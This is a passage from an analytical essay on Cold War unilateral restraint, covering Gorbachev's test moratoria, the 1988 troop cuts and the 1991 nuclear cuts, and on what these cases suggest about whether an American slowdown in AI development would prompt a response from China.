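The United States had tried to prove that it was complying by publicising the destruction of its stocks and inviting the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. But a senior Russian academic later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever the proof. If so, Soviet generals may have seen their own programme partly as a response to an imagined American one. The convention had no inspections that could have corrected either side's beliefs.

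Soviet cheating did limited damage to American security because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A leader that stopped developing advanced AI might have no comparable protection if the follower continued in secret.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, and it lasted about 19 months. The United States conducted more than 20 tests in that time, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

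Reagan had several reasons to refuse. His administration was developing new nuclear weapons, while the Soviet build-up had slowed. Some officials thought the Soviet Union had deliberately run unusually many tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that a joint moratorium would leave the United States unable to catch up. Officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's missile-defence programme, SDI. A Soviet document from the following year suggests they were at least partly right, since it lists limits on testing as a way to constrain American space weapons.

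Gorbachev's announcement also looked like propaganda. He wrote to Reagan only a day before telling the world, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Washington rushed to publicise a counteroffer inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and Moscow dismissed it as a distraction.

The moratorium may still have had some delayed effect. The two governments began expert talks on testing in July 1986, visited each other's test sites in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two treaties limiting underground explosions that they had signed in the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject. They also cite scholars who believe that Gorbachev's persistence weakened Western distrust. But the treaties only limited the size of tests, and Reagan had been seeking better verification before the moratorium began.

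In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a second moratorium, for one year. It was nearly the same as the first, which had failed to persuade an earlier American government to stop testing. This time the moratorium prompted a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, and the United States stopped testing in October 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had largely finished its nuclear build-up.

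When one country holds back first, the other country's legislature can respond in kind even if its executive does not. The Soviet Union promised in 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, and Gorbachev continued its halt to testing them. The Reagan administration still tested one in 1985. Congress then cut off money for tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union held back, and it kept some form of this restriction until 1995.

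### The troop cuts of 1988 and the nuclear cuts of 1991

Gorbachev made his largest concession in December 1988, when he told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. These withdrawals went further than anything NATO had proposed in 14 years of talks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said they would remove the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe.

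NATO responded with smaller concessions. It agreed to negotiate over aircraft and helicopters, cancelled a new short-range nuclear missile and promised to review its military strategy. In 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Bunn and Holloway classify the Soviet cuts as GRIT and think they had more important long-term results than any other unilateral step they examined.

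Unilateral restraint also drew a quick response in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev replied eight days later.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range nuclear weapons | More than 3,000 to dismantle and more than 1,000 to store | More than 10,000 to withdraw, many of them to dismantle |
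| Long-range forces taken off alert | Bombers, and missiles already due for scrapping | Bombers and 503 missiles |
| Programmes stopped | Two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile | A small mobile missile and a new short-range missile |

Bush acted soon after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. A treaty might have taken years, and the Soviet Union lasted only until December. Bush also wanted to save money. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program".

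Gorbachev had to persuade officials who doubted that the American offer was genuine. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, which may have helped. Bush had sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before speaking on television. The two men had also worked together for years by then.

No treaty made the cuts to short-range weapons binding, and neither side could fully verify them. The exchange is good evidence that two governments can disarm quickly when both want to, but weaker evidence about how to persuade a reluctant rival.

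### The lesson Chinese strategists are said to draw

McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists blame Soviet arms-control concessions for hastening Soviet decline, but his report is second-hand and he names no particular text. Still, people in Moscow said similar things at the time. Bunn and Holloway describe how Soviet generals complained that NATO had not reciprocated adequately and had refused to discuss naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many who thought Gorbachev had conceded too much supported the coup against him in August 1991.

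Some Western scholarship supports part of this view. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Reagan and Bush used arms control to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour. They sought limits on weapons the Soviet Union had more of, while leaving American advantages in high technology unconstrained.

However, the unfavourable bargain did not necessarily cause the Soviet collapse. The Soviet economy was already in trouble, and the cuts saved money. The Soviet Union also lost its allies because Gorbachev would not use force to keep Communist governments in power, and no arms-control agreement required that restraint.

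Chinese views of the Soviet collapse are also more varied than McGuire's summary suggests. In *China's Communist Party* (2008), the political scientist David Shambaugh surveyed Chinese writing on the collapse and found that it cited many causes, including the burden of military spending. In a widely reported 2012 speech, Xi blamed wavering ideals and the party's loss of control over the army. Someone who thinks the arms race exhausted the Soviet Union could draw the opposite lesson about arms control.

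China has itself practiced unilateral restraint by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has proposed that other nuclear powers promise the same. In a comment published with Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, urges the United States to question China about the proposal instead of dismissing it. He also notes that China resists a formal agreement with the United States to announce missile launches but now gives notice of some.

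If McGuire is right about Chinese strategists, they may see an American slowdown as the kind of concession a declining power makes and wait for more, rather than feel reassured.

### Why some steps got a response

| Step | Easy to reverse? | Did it cost real capability? | Could the rival see it? | Did the rival already want a deal? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958 | Yes | Some | Mostly | Partly | Matched until 1961 |
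| Atmospheric test halt, 1963 | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | A treaty within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Less so after stocks were gone | Little | Partly | Not on separate terms | A treaty that the Soviet Union broke |
| Test halt, 1985 | Yes | Some | Mostly | No | No matching halt |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | No | A lot | Yes | Partly | Smaller concessions, then a treaty |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | At first | Little for the United States | Partly | Yes | Matched in eight days |

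Bidgood and Revill advise that states seeking a response take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Their cases only partly support this. Kennedy in 1963 and Bush in 1991 got the fastest responses with steps that required little sacrifice and that they could have reversed. In both cases, the rival already wanted an agreement.

A step that requires a sacrifice may matter more when the rival is suspicious. Gorbachev's troop cuts were convincing because a government planning to attack Western Europe would not have made them. Concessions build trust in the same way in Kydd's trust game. But the cuts also left Gorbachev with little to trade and exposed him to political attack at home.

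Bunn and Holloway found that conditional offers worked most often, partly because a leader can defend them more easily at home. Private talks usually prepared for these offers. But conditions do not always help. When President Carter wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, he asked for Soviet concessions in return. The Soviet Union had no such bomb to cancel and offered only that both sides renounce it. The United States rejected this as inadequate, but did not carry out its plan to deploy the bomb in Germany.

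These cases may make restraint look more successful than it is, because people remember successes better. Eight of the nine steps in Bunn and Holloway's summary table got at least a partial response. But the table leaves out Carter's offer and Gorbachev's first nuclear test moratorium, and it predates two more recent promises. In 2019, Russia promised not to deploy medium-range missiles unless the United States did so first. The United States, which had accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, did not take up the promise, and Russia abandoned it in 2025. In 2022, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and Russia and China reacted negatively. Adding these four lowers the count to 8 out of 13. Even that isn't a reliable success rate, since nobody has a complete list of attempts and most of the known ones involve the same two countries.

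The United States would lose real capability by slowing down in AI, which could make the slowdown a convincing signal. But China could not easily see it, American companies could reverse it quickly, and China has not shown that it wants limits on training. Bidgood and Revill also suggest that restraint is more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off, whereas AI development is speeding up. Reagan refused to stop testing in 1985 because he thought the United States still had to catch up. For the same reason, China, which is behind in AI, could refuse an American invitation to slow down.
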